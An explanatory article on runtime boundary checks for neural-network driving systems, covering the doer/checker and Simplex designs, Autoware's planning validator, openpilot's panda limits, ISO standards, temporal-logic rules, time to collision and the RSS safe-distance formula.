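# Rule-based runtime checks on learned driving systems: what they catch and what they miss

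## What a runtime check is and where it sits in the car

In an automated vehicle, software does some or all of the driving. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by an engineer. Networks handle messy traffic better than hand-written rules do, but they also make mistakes, and nobody can list in advance when these will happen. Many developers therefore add a runtime check, a much smaller program that compares the networks' output with limits engineers have already set and keeps the car from acting on anything outside them. Unlike testing before release, the check runs while the car drives.

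### From the sensors to the brakes

The example from here on is a car driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) behind another vehicle. The two exchange no messages, so the car can determine the other vehicle's speed only through its own perception.

Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) send raw data to the perception software, which turns it into an object list giving the class, position, size and velocity of each road user. The *Perception component reference implementation design* for Autoware, an open-source driving system, describes the steps. A neural network finds the objects in each frame of lidar data and gives their position, shape and class. A tracker then matches objects between frames, assigns each an identity and estimates its velocity. By default, the tracker publishes its results ten times a second.

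The other vehicle's velocity is therefore an estimate built on other estimates. In the simplest case,

$$v_{\text{other}} = v_{\text{own}} + \frac{\Delta d}{\Delta t}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two vehicles. If the gap stays the same, the other vehicle is also doing 20 m/s. If the gap shrinks by 0.8 m in 0.1 s, the other vehicle is doing 12 m/s. An error of only 20 cm in one of the two positions would shift the answer by 2 m/s, which is a good reason to combine many frames. Where the car has radar, the tracker can use that as well, but the software further along still receives a single velocity for each road user.

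Prediction software estimates how each object will move over the next few seconds. The planner, which may be learned or hand-written, then chooses the car's trajectory, a planned path with a time and a speed at each point. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, a trajectory usually lasts 10 seconds, with a point every 0.1 s. Control software turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car should brake if the object list gives the speed of the vehicle ahead as 12 m/s, but it has no need to slow down if the list gives 20 m/s. In this basic chain, nothing after the object list measures the other vehicle's speed again.

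Engineers used to write most of these steps by hand, as separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the move to end-to-end systems, in which developers train the whole chain towards the final driving behaviour. The learned part may output a trajectory, a few waypoints, or steering and throttle values directly. Tesla has gone furthest. Teslarati quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describing a single network in which training corrections flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The robotaxi company Waymo also uses learned models for perception, prediction and trajectories, but its model still outputs explicit objects and road elements, partly so that other software can validate them in the car (*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Autoware is more conservative. Its *Architecture 2.0* keeps the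 hand-written planner as the default and lets users select a learned one at launch.

These choices affect which values a rule can check. For example, a rule can't check an object list if the network goes from camera pixels to steering without producing one.

### Why developers cannot verify the networks beforehand

The obvious alternative to a runtime check would be a proof, before the car leaves the factory, that the network always behaves correctly. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states what such a proof must show. Let $f$ be the network, $X$ the set of inputs it may receive and $\psi$ the property that its output must have. Then

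$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

A proof has to cover every input $x$, whereas a test covers only one. Exact proof methods become much slower as networks grow. Faster methods compute a region that is guaranteed to contain every possible output, but it often also includes outputs the network cannot produce. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that these methods can therefore report violations that do not exist.

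Size may be a lesser problem than specifying what to prove. A proof requires written definitions of $X$ and $\psi$, and no formula picks out the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that it can be unclear what correctness means for a network. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly settled for a narrower property, local robustness. It requires that a network which classifies one image correctly also give the same answer for every image within a small distance of it. This is useful, but it doesn't establish how the network will classify a scene unlike any of the images in the proof.

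Road testing does not fill the gap either. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) makes a rough calculation from New York's medallion taxis, which drive about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. If crashes occur independently at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $t$ miles is $e^{-\lambda t}$. At the taxis' rate, this chance falls to 5% only after 401 million miles. A developer would therefore have to drive that far without such a crash to claim with 95% confidence that its cars do at least as well as the taxis. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) draws on somewhat over half that distance, which the company took years to accumulate while it kept changing the software.

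### A yes-or-no test on a value

A boundary check is a fixed rule, run while the car drives, that accepts or rejects an output by comparing it with limits set in advance. The outputs it accepts form its accepted range. For a single number, the range may be an interval. For example, a rule might accept any reported road speed between 0 and 70 m/s. For a trajectory, the range is a more complicated set, but the check still either accepts or rejects. The checker is the software that runs the boundary checks and acts on the result. After a rejection, the car needs a fallback, such as following a simpler trajectory or stopping.

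A boundary check can sit at three places in the chain. A check on the object list tests the objects the car has detected. Autoware, for instance, can remove a detected object if the lidar returned no obstacle points from it. A check on the trajectory can reject a plan that leaves the drivable area or passes too close to another road user. Autoware sends trajectories from both its learned planner and its hand-written one through the same validator. A check on the commands can cap how hard the car brakes or how fast it turns the wheel.

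The position of a check determines which errors it can catch. Zero braking is an ordinary command, so a check that receives only commands cannot flag it as an error when the vehicle ahead has slowed to 12 m/s. A check on the trajectory can compare the planned path with the object list, which makes it more useful but also dependent on the list being correct.

### One component acts, another checks

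The idea of guarding a complex program with a simple one is older than learned driving. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues described Simplex, an architecture for control systems that had to rely on software too complex to verify. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle, "using simplicity to control complexity", with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified program stops it from adding, deleting or altering items and then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the output is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

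Driving commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because a simple program can confirm that the list is in order but not that a steering command is the right one. The checker in Simplex therefore tests only whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and, in Sha's account, accepts the others without confirming that they are right. The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, but it should keep the aircraft within the region where a simpler controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, could hold it stable.

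*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The arrangement is attractive for learned driving because nobody has to understand how the learned controller works. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows that a safety proof for the whole system can treat the main controller as a black box. The proof needs a safe backup controller, a model of how the vehicle behaves, and a switch that holds the main controller to agreed limits.

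Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the same division of labour to automated vehicles under the name "doer/checker". In Koopman and Wagner's version, the learned software drives, while a monitor without any machine learning enforces the limits and shuts the system down when it detects a violation. Because all the safety requirements fall on the monitor, a mistake by the learned software may make the car stop unnecessarily but should not make it hit anything. Their working example was a simple automatic shutdown for excessive speed on an unmanned ground vehicle.

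The design is justified by the claim that engineers can verify a small checker even though they cannot verify a large network. This is true of the checker's code, because a rule with a few inputs and branches has a specification that fits on a page, and existing tools can prove that the code meets it. Such a proof does not establish that the specification is right or that the rule's inputs are accurate. Koopman's test for these designs is to suppose that the doer is trying to cause harm and knows every detail of the system. If the doer could succeed, it is safety-critical and needs the same rigour as the checker. Perception fails this test wherever the checker relies on the object list that perception produced, since a false velocity in the list can make a dangerous trajectory look safe.

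Others doubt that the checker can stay small. *Certified Control* (2021) lists three properties a runtime monitor must have and argues that, for cars, the classic design is unlikely to achieve all of them. Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based, which gives up some of the simplicity that made verification possible. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes two working systems, a balancing pendulum and an obstacle-avoiding rover, and reports that keeping the two components separate added considerable complexity to both hardware and software. Advocates of learned driving make perhaps the most defensible version of the claim. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) argues that simple, interpretable methods cannot make general driving decisions but can ensure that a vehicle does not cause harm in one very specific way, which implies that each rule covers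 the harm its writer had in mind.

### The four results of a check

An output is either safe or unsafe, and the checker either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible results. In the example, suppose the planner proposes to hold 20 m/s, and the gap is short enough that this is safe only if the vehicle ahead is also doing 20 m/s. The checker takes that vehicle's speed from the object list.

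| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Holding 20 m/s is safe** | Correct accept: the vehicle ahead does 20 m/s and the list gives 20 | False alarm: the vehicle ahead does 20 m/s but the list gives 12 |
| **Holding 20 m/s is unsafe** | Miss: the vehicle ahead does 12 m/s but the list gives 20 | Correct reject: the vehicle ahead does 12 m/s and the list gives 12 |

People are much more likely to notice a false alarm than a miss. In a false alarm, the car brakes on an open road, the passengers complain, and the checker can log the time and the rule. An engineer can then replay the recording, see that the road was clear, and adjust the limit.

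A miss produces no such event. The car carries on, and the checker's log looks the same as it does after a correct accept. At ten object lists a second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 lists, and no one is going to review the ones that passed. A miss usually doesn't end in a crash either, because the vehicle ahead may speed up again, or a better estimate may arrive a few frames later, in time for the car to brake. The result is a silent failure, which raises no alarm while the system appears to be working. The first sign of it may be a collision, unless a human driver has to intervene first or someone finds it by searching the recordings for bad driving, as Waymo does with a separate AI model it calls the Critic.

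This imbalance can also distort how developers adjust the limits. Koopman's *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns that if a company measures progress by how seldom the safety mechanisms step in, its staff come under pressure to reduce interventions. Widening the accepted range does this by removing false alarms, but it can also turn correct rejects into misses. Both changes look like improvement in the log because both reduce the number of interventions.

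## How rules and contracts are specified in advance

To design a boundary check, engineers usually start by listing the hazards and deriving a safety requirement from each one. They then turn each requirement into a condition the car can measure, choose a threshold, and decide what the car does when the measured value crosses it.

### From a hazard to a limit

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies these steps to a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. A US government research centre did the work for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

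To find hazards, they listed 24 functions of the system and checked each against seven guidewords, which describe ways a function can go wrong. For example, one function calculates the steering torque needed to return the car to its path. Its possible malfunctions included too much torque, too little, torque in the wrong direction, and torque stuck at a constant value. In total, they identified 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. They combined these results with those of a second method and arrived at five hazards for the whole vehicle. In one, the system steers too much and takes the car out of its lane.

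They then ranked the hazards using ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in electronics. An analyst grades how severe the injuries could be (S1 to S3), how often the car is in that situation (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm (C1 to C3). A table in the standard converts these grades into a level, which amounts to adding the three digits: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower totals need only ordinary quality management. The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test whatever guards against the hazard. For example, leaving the lane at over 100 km/h on a divided highway with an inattentive driver scores S3, E4 and C3, which gives a D. Steering too much got a D at every level of automation, but steering too little got only a B where the system keeps the driver engaged, presumably because an attentive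 driver can correct it.

The requirement "Prevent excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane" gives a checker no values to compare. Becker and colleagues therefore derived 73 more detailed requirements. One is effectively a boundary check, which requires the system to move to a safe state and notify the driver if the calculated torque exceeds the system's limit. They give 3 newton-metres as an example. A limit at that level can let the driver overpower the system by hand, but it may also restrict how tight a curve the system can follow. Another requirement caps sideways acceleration at "TBD m/s²". The hazard analysis can establish that a cap is necessary, but its value must come from another source, such as vehicle tests.

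When a rule is violated, the system's response depends on whether a driver can take over. If an attentive driver is present, the system may be able to switch itself off immediately. Otherwise, the options include slowing down while steering to the roadside, or stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that stopping in the lane might be considered unsafe in other circumstances, but it may still be better than driving on with a faulty system.

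They require the system to check the torque for both "validity" and "correctness". A value is valid if it is in the permitted set, and correct if it is the right one from that set. A boundary check can only establish validity. If the car needs 1 newton-metre to the left and the software calculates 1 newton-metre to the right, a limit of 3 newton-metres won't catch the error because both values are within it.

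### openpilot's two requirements

openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai. It steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road. The company's documentation page *Safety* describes how its hazard analysis led to two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car must also not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely.

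The first requirement is easy to turn into code. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on the company's blog, describes the panda, a small device that sits between openpilot and the car's internal network. Its software keeps a yes-or-no variable called "controls_allowed". Turning on cruise control sets it to yes, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake sets it to no. The panda passes on control messages only while the variable is yes.

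The second requirement needs a number, because no sensor measures "too quickly". comma.ai took its limits from ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the international standards for lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control. Under these limits, the car takes 0.9 s of maximum actuation to move 1 m sideways. If the sideways acceleration $a$ were constant over that time, it would be

$$a = \frac{2d}{t^2} = \frac{2 \times 1}{0.9^2} \approx 2.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

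At 20 m/s, the car travels 18 m forward in those 0.9 s. If the driver needed 1.5 s to respond, the same acceleration would put the car 2.8 m off its line, which is most of a lane. The limit is therefore adequate only for a driver who is already watching, so comma.ai's safety model also includes driver monitoring.

The panda compares openpilot's commands with limits, regardless of how openpilot produced them. The blog post concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, and it invites users to modify the driving models as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. This strong claim holds because the rule covers so little. It does not check whether openpilot has chosen the right lane or detected the vehicle ahead. A car can drift slowly towards a barrier without ever exceeding the steering limits. Like any check that receives only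 commands, the panda also cannot flag a failure to brake.

comma.ai accepts this gap because, in a system with an attentive driver, "doing nothing is always a safe option". The driver is there to brake. A car without a driver can't rely on that argument, so its rules also have to cover what the car fails to do.

### Contracts between components

A limit on a command concerns a single output. To reason about how several components depend on each other, engineers can write a contract for each one. A contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is what the component assumes about its inputs and $G$ is what it guarantees about its outputs. A component satisfies the contract if

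$$A \Rightarrow G$$

holds for everything it does. Suppose a component assumes that its input $i$ is at most 2 and guarantees that its output $o$ is at most $2i + 1$. For an input of 2, an output of 5 satisfies the contract and an output of 6 breaks it. For an input of 3, the assumption is false and the component may output anything.

Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use contracts to work out which component caused a failure. In their method, a contract is active if its assumption and guarantee both hold, fails if the assumption holds but the guarantee doesn't, and is idle if the assumption is false.

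Their main example comes from Alice, the vehicle that Caltech entered in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government race for driverless cars. In a scenario modelled loosely on Alice's test drives, the vehicle approaches an intersection where three other cars are already waiting. It brakes to give way, which tilts its lidars towards the ground, so they briefly stop detecting the other cars. Once Alice has stopped, the lidars tilt back up and detect the cars again. The software now treats them as new arrivals, gives Alice the next turn, and drives it into the occupied intersection.

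The contract for Alice's perception covers the three positions where another car may be waiting. Let $c_k$ be true if a car really is at position $k$, and let $\hat{c}_k$ be true if perception reports one there. Then

$$A:\ \neg\,\text{poor visibility} \qquad\qquad G:\ \hat{c}_k \Leftrightarrow c_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, 2, 3$$

The perception contract requires that, unless visibility is poor, perception reports a car at each position exactly when there is one. The planner's contract specifies how Alice moves up the queue as other cars leave. A third contract, for the component that controls Alice's speed, allows Alice to move only when it is first in the queue.

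In the log that Graebener and colleagues analyse, visibility is good throughout and all three cars stay still, but Alice starts to move. The researchers followed the links between the contracts and had to check only 50 of the 656 statements to find the cause. Perception had missed the cars at one time step. Its contract failed because its assumption held but its guarantee did not.

If visibility had been poor, the contract would have been idle, and perception could have reported any combination of cars, or none, without breaking it. In the paper's words, once the assumptions fail, "any behavior is allowed". Another rule then has to cover poor visibility, perhaps by making the car stop and wait, and the car has to detect that visibility is poor. The result also depends on how the assumption is worded. If the engineers had counted a lidar pointing at the ground as poor visibility, the same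 missed cars would have left the contract idle instead of failed.

This contract is also hard to use as a runtime check because its guarantee compares the reported cars with the real ones. An engineer can identify the real cars when reviewing a test drive, but a car on the road has only what its perception reports. A checker would need a weaker condition that it can measure. For example, it could reject an object list from which three stationary cars have vanished at once. This would have caught Alice's error, but it would miss a car that perception had never detected.

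### Rules about time

Many driving rules concern the order of events or how long something lasts. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys its use for traffic law and includes the example that, if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection.

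Some versions of the logic can also set deadlines. Let $d$ be the gap to the vehicle ahead and $d_{\min}$ the smallest acceptable gap. A rule might be

$$\Box\,\big(\, d < d_{\min} \ \Rightarrow\ \Diamond_{[0,\,2\,\text{s}]}\ d \geq d_{\min} \,\big)$$

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some moment within the next 2 seconds", so the formula requires that whenever the gap is too short, it must be long enough again within 2 seconds. The simpler rule $d \geq d_{\min}$ would count a violation as soon as another driver cut in, even if the car had done nothing wrong. The timed rule gives the car 2 seconds to drop back.

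Signal temporal logic measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or breaks a rule. For a minimum gap of 30 m, a gap of 34 m scores +4 and a gap of 27 m scores −3. The score for "always keep the minimum gap" is the lowest score along the trajectory. A checker can therefore detect a shrinking margin before the car breaks the rule.

Manas and colleagues describe several projects that have translated parts of German traffic law into such formulas, including the rules on following distance and overtaking. Encoding an entire traffic code is hard, so researchers tend to start with a subset, such as highway driving. Rules can also conflict, as when a car has to cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. One solution is a "rulebook" that ranks the rules so that the car breaks the less important one. Writing a rule in logic makes it precise, but the 2 seconds or the 30 metres must be chosen separately,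 and the value of $d$ still comes from the object list.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that looks extremely strict on paper can still be too loose for a check that runs all day. If a check wrongly rejects a safe output with probability $p$ and runs $r$ times a second, the average time between false alarms is

$$T = \frac{1}{p\,r}$$

Suppose the check runs 10 times a second and raises one false alarm per 100,000 checks. It is right on 99.999% of safe outputs, but $T$ is only 10,000 seconds, so the car intervenes unnecessarily about every 2.8 hours. With 20 such rules whose false alarms occur at different times, it would do so about every 8 minutes. For a single rule to raise only one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, $p$ would have to be about 1 in 36 million.

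Widening the range of values a rule accepts reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. For example, a rule might reject an object list if the reported speed of the vehicle ahead has jumped by more than a set limit since the previous list. If noise in normal operation makes that speed jump by amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, a limit of 2.2 m/s gives about one false alarm per 100,000 checks, and a limit of 2.7 m/s gives about one per 10 million. But the wider limit also misses every false jump between 2.2 and 2.7 m/s. Real sensor noise usually produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does, so a real limit would probably have to be wider still.

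Developers can also have the checker wait for several rejections in a row before it acts. Waiting for three rejections delays the response by 0.2 s, which is 4 m of travel at 20 m/s. It also prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because a tracker builds each estimate on earlier ones, so an error in one list is likely to recur in the next.

Published values don't settle which threshold to use. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in an online catalogue of safety measures, covers the rate at which sideways acceleration changes. It lists a target of 0.1 g per second from a source on safety in curves and one five times as high, 0.5 g per second, from a United Nations steering regulation. It also notes that other upper bounds exist and rates the measure's validity for use while driving as low. Becker and colleagues require designers to limit false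 alarms, but only to a level "commensurate with the safety analysis", so each developer has to work out that level.

### What the standards ask for

Four standards are relevant to these rules, and they differ mainly in the kind of cause they address. In the running example, the object list gives the speed of the vehicle ahead as 20 m/s when its true speed is 12 m/s.

An error caused by a broken circuit falls under ISO 26262. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) limits this standard to hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems and excludes their nominal performance. Developers have to trace each rule back to a hazard and its level, as Becker and colleagues did under the first edition. The current edition dates from 2018. In October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of the next edition's Part 8, which covers supporting processes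 such as managing safety requirements and verification.

The error could also occur with every part working as designed, for instance because the tracker handles an unusual vehicle badly. ISO 21448 covers such cases, giving guidance on avoiding unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which may lie in a component's performance or in its specification (ISO, 2022). A missing or badly chosen rule is an insufficiency of specification, so the standard applies to the rules as well as to the software they check. The 2022 edition is still current, and a successor has been at the working-draft stage since July 2026.

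ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers the risk from AI components' "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors (ISO, 2024). It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. A boundary check could be part of the evidence, but the developer would still have to show which wrong outputs it catches. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

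IEEE 2846 sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a number of common scenarios. A rule about a safe gap has to assume, for example, how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. If that vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², it will stop in 25 m instead of 33 m, so a car behind it needs about 8 m more room. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of formulas for safe distances, depends on such values. The standard's assumptions are based on how other road users move (their kinematic properties), according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022). IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) reports that an amendment with additional scenarios and road users followed in May 2026. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing the values. IEEE's working group places perception and prediction errors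 outside the standard's scope, so a developer could follow it in full and still compute the safe gap from a wrong speed.

None of the four can supply a rule for a hazard nobody thought of. Becker and colleagues note that even their list of 153 malfunctions is not exhaustive, because it depends on how the analysts define the system's functions, how they interpret the guidewords and what they judge possible. Similarly, the contract for Alice's planner specifies what to do when one, two or three cars leave the intersection, but not when cars stay where they are and drop out of view because Alice has braked.

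## Checks on the planned trajectory

Checks on a planned trajectory differ mainly in how much information they need about the world outside the car. Some need only the trajectory and the car's own motion, while others also need a map or the position and speed of every nearby road user.

| Kind of check | Inputs it relies on | An error it catches | An error it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and physics | The trajectory and the car's own motion | A bend too sharp for the speed | A smooth path into a stopped lorry |
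| Map and law | A map, the car's position on it and the colour of traffic lights | A path across a red light | A path through roadworks newer than the map |
| Collision | Positions and speeds of other road users, usually from the object list | Driving too close to the vehicle ahead | A path into a vehicle that is missing from the list |
| Reachable sets | The object list, the map and the traffic rules | A plan that is safe only if others behave as predicted | A path into someone who breaks the rules |

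### Form and physics

The simplest checks test whether a trajectory is complete, recent and physically possible. Autoware runs them in its planning validator, the last program to handle a trajectory before the control software. The learned planner in Autoware 2.0.0, the Diffusion Planner, builds trajectories by gradually refining random noise. Autoware sends the planner's first candidate to a module that can adjust it, then to the validator.

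Autoware's *Planning Validator* lists four groups of checks, which cover the trajectory's age, its shape, collisions at intersections and collisions from behind. Age matters because the car keeps moving while the software works. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 m in half a second, so a plan half a second old starts 10 m behind the car and doesn't reflect anything that has happened since.

As a first check on shape, Autoware's *Trajectory Checker* rejects any trajectory that contains an infinite value or a NaN ("not a number"), which software produces when a result is undefined, such as zero divided by zero. NaN needs its own check because a computer treats any greater-than or less-than comparison with it as false, so a rule that rejects accelerations greater than 9.8 m/s² would let a NaN through.

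Most of the other checks compare the path with what a car can physically do. The sharpness of a bend is its curvature $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by its radius. A car that follows the bend at speed $v$ has a sideways acceleration of

$$a_{\text{lat}} = v^2 \kappa$$

At 15 m/s, a curvature of 0.02 per metre (a radius of 50 m) requires a lateral acceleration of 4.5 m/s², which passes a limit of 9.8 m/s². A curvature of 0.05 per metre (a radius of 20 m) requires 11.25 m/s² and fails. Lateral acceleration increases with the square of speed, so the gentler bend also fails at 25 m/s, where the car would need 12.5 m/s². The limit is roughly what ordinary tyres can provide on dry asphalt. On a slippery road where they provide only 4 m/s², the car would slide out of the 50 m bend at 15 m/s even though the plan had passed the check.

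A trajectory can pass this check even if the car cannot steer fast enough to follow it. Suppose the car is turning left with a curvature of 0.02 per metre and the plan has it turning right just as sharply 0.1 s later. The sideways acceleration is 4.5 m/s² before and after, which is within the limit. But in a car with 2.8 m between its axles, the front wheels would have to turn about 0.11 radians in that time, a rate of 1.1 radians per second. Autoware therefore also limits the steering angle, the steering rate and how quickly the sideways acceleration changes.

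The validator then compares the trajectory with the car's current state and the previous plan. For example, the trajectory must run close to the car's current position and at roughly its current speed. These comparisons can't detect an error in the car's estimated position. If the estimate is off by a lane's width, the planner starts from the same wrong position, so the trajectory still matches the estimate.

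The validator compares each plan with the previous one near the car and rejects a sideways jump of more than 0.5 m. This catches a plan that suddenly starts in the next lane. The validator allows abrupt changes further ahead because the plan must change if a pedestrian steps into the road. As a result, it also accepts plans from a planner that alternates between passing a parked van on the left and on the right.

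A trajectory must also be long enough for the car to stop within it. Braking at $b$ from speed $v$ takes $v^2/(2b)$, so at 15 m/s and 5 m/s² the car needs 22.5 m. If the trajectory ends after 15 m, the car could reach the end still moving, with no instructions for what to do next. The rule checks only whether the trajectory covers the stopping distance, not whether the road is clear.

All these checks take little computation and need no information about other road users. They catch stalled software, calculation errors and manoeuvres the car cannot perform, so they are useful behind a learned planner that might occasionally output nonsense. But a plan to hold 20 m/s on a straight road has no curvature or acceleration and is long enough, so it passes every check whether the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 m/s, moving at 12 m/s or stopped.

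### The map and the law

To test whether a trajectory stays on the road, the checker needs the road's location. Autoware uses an HD map, a detailed digital map that includes the edges of each lane. Autoware is also developing a safety gate that will discard unsafe candidate trajectories before the validator receives one. Version 2.0.0 includes the gate but does not launch it.

In *Trajectory safety filter*, Autoware's earlier description of the gate, the gate removes any trajectory that goes outside all the mapped lanes within the next 3 s (60 m at 20 m/s). The newer *Detailed architectural interface* lists checks for vehicle limits, map boundaries that the car must not cross, traffic lights and crosswalks. Checking for these boundaries instead of lane edges presumably lets the car cross a painted line when it has to pass an obstacle.

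A red-light rule gets the position of the stop line and the light governing each lane from the map, and the light's colour from perception. It can then reject any trajectory that crosses the line while the light is red.

Amber is harder to turn into a rule. A car that is doing 20 m/s, takes 0.5 s to respond and brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² needs 77 m to stop. If the amber lasts 3 s, the car covers only 60 m before the light turns red. If it is 70 m from the line when the amber appears, it can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line in time. Traffic engineers call this the dilemma zone. A rule that rejects every crossing after the light turns red would force the car to brake harder, at about 3.3 m/s², which might be acceptable on a dry road but not with a lorry close behind.

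To check right of way, a checker has to determine which road has priority, who else is approaching and whether the car would get in their way. Manas and colleagues describe a project in which the rules for urban intersections, including right of way and traffic lights, were written in temporal logic with deadlines. In another project, the software looks up the traffic rules for the current scene in a database and removes forbidden manoeuvres from the planner's options before it chooses. In a no-passing zone, for example, the software disables lane changes for overtaking.

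These checks catch plans that are unacceptable however smooth they are, such as driving on the pavement or through a red light. They depend on an accurate map and an accurate estimate of the car's position on it. If roadworks have moved the lanes since the road was surveyed, the checker may reject the correct path and accept the closed one. Even with a perfect map, a plan that follows the lanes and obeys the lights can still lead to a collision with the vehicle ahead.

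### Time to collision

The simplest measure of a coming collision is how long it would take if nobody changed speed. For a car at speed $v_r$ behind a vehicle at speed $v_f$, with a gap of $d$ between them, the time to collision is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_r - v_f}$$

In the running example, the car travels at 20 m/s and the vehicle ahead at 12 m/s, so a 30 m gap gives a time to collision of 3.75 s. The early version of Autoware's safety gate calculates the time to collision along the whole trajectory, using the predicted movements of objects, and rejects the trajectory if the value falls below 2 s at any point in the next 3 s. If both speeds stay constant, the gap shrinks to 16 m after 1.75 s and the time to collision reaches 2 s, so the gate would reject the plan immediately. With a 50 m gap, the time to collision would still be 3.25 s after 3 s, and the plan would pass. The newer list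 of the gate's built-in checks doesn't include a test for collisions with other vehicles.

Comparing arrival times works better where paths cross. Autoware's *Intersection Collision Checker*, part of the validator, uses the map to find lanes that conflict with the car's turn. It then groups the lidar points in each lane into clusters, tracks the nearest cluster and fits a straight line to its recent distances to estimate its speed. If the car and the other vehicle would reach the crossing point within 1 s of each other, and this remains true for 0.5 s, the checker judges the trajectory unsafe. For example, suppose the car will arrive in 4 s and a vehicle 45 m from the crossing point is approaching at 12 m/s. That vehicle will arrive in 3.75 s, so the plan fails. At 8 m/s, it would arrive in 5.6 s and the plan would pass.

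This check does not use the object list, so it can catch a vehicle that the perception network has missed. It does need the map to find the relevant lanes, and its method for selecting them works only in countries that drive on the left. It also uses the traffic lights. When the car turns left on a green or amber light, the check ignores straight-ahead traffic in the lanes leading into the destination road. If perception reports a red light as green, the red-light rule fails and the collision check also leaves out those lanes.

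A more basic weakness of time to collision is that it is infinite when both vehicles travel at the same speed, even if they are doing 20 m/s only 5 m apart. Suppose the vehicle ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², and the car behind responds after 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s². They collide 1.2 s after the vehicle ahead begins to brake. A rule for following distance therefore has to allow for what the other driver might do next.

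### Deriving the safe distance in RSS

RSS provides such a rule. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They observe that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. They aim instead for an automated car that never causes a crash.

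They base this on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, and turn it into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way when someone else fails to give it. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a formula for the smallest safe gap. In the worst case, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind may accelerate at its maximum rate $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$ until it stops.

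During the response time, the car behind covers at most

$$v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a \rho^2$$

By then its speed has risen to $v_r + a\rho$, so braking to a stop takes a further

$$\frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2 b_{\min}}$$

Meanwhile, the vehicle ahead brakes at up to $b_{\max}$ and stops after

$$\frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}}$$

The gap must make up the difference between what the car behind needs and what the vehicle ahead covers:

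$$d_{\min} = \max\!\left(0,\; v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}}\right)$$

The maximum with zero covers cases where the vehicle ahead is so much faster that the formula would give a negative gap.

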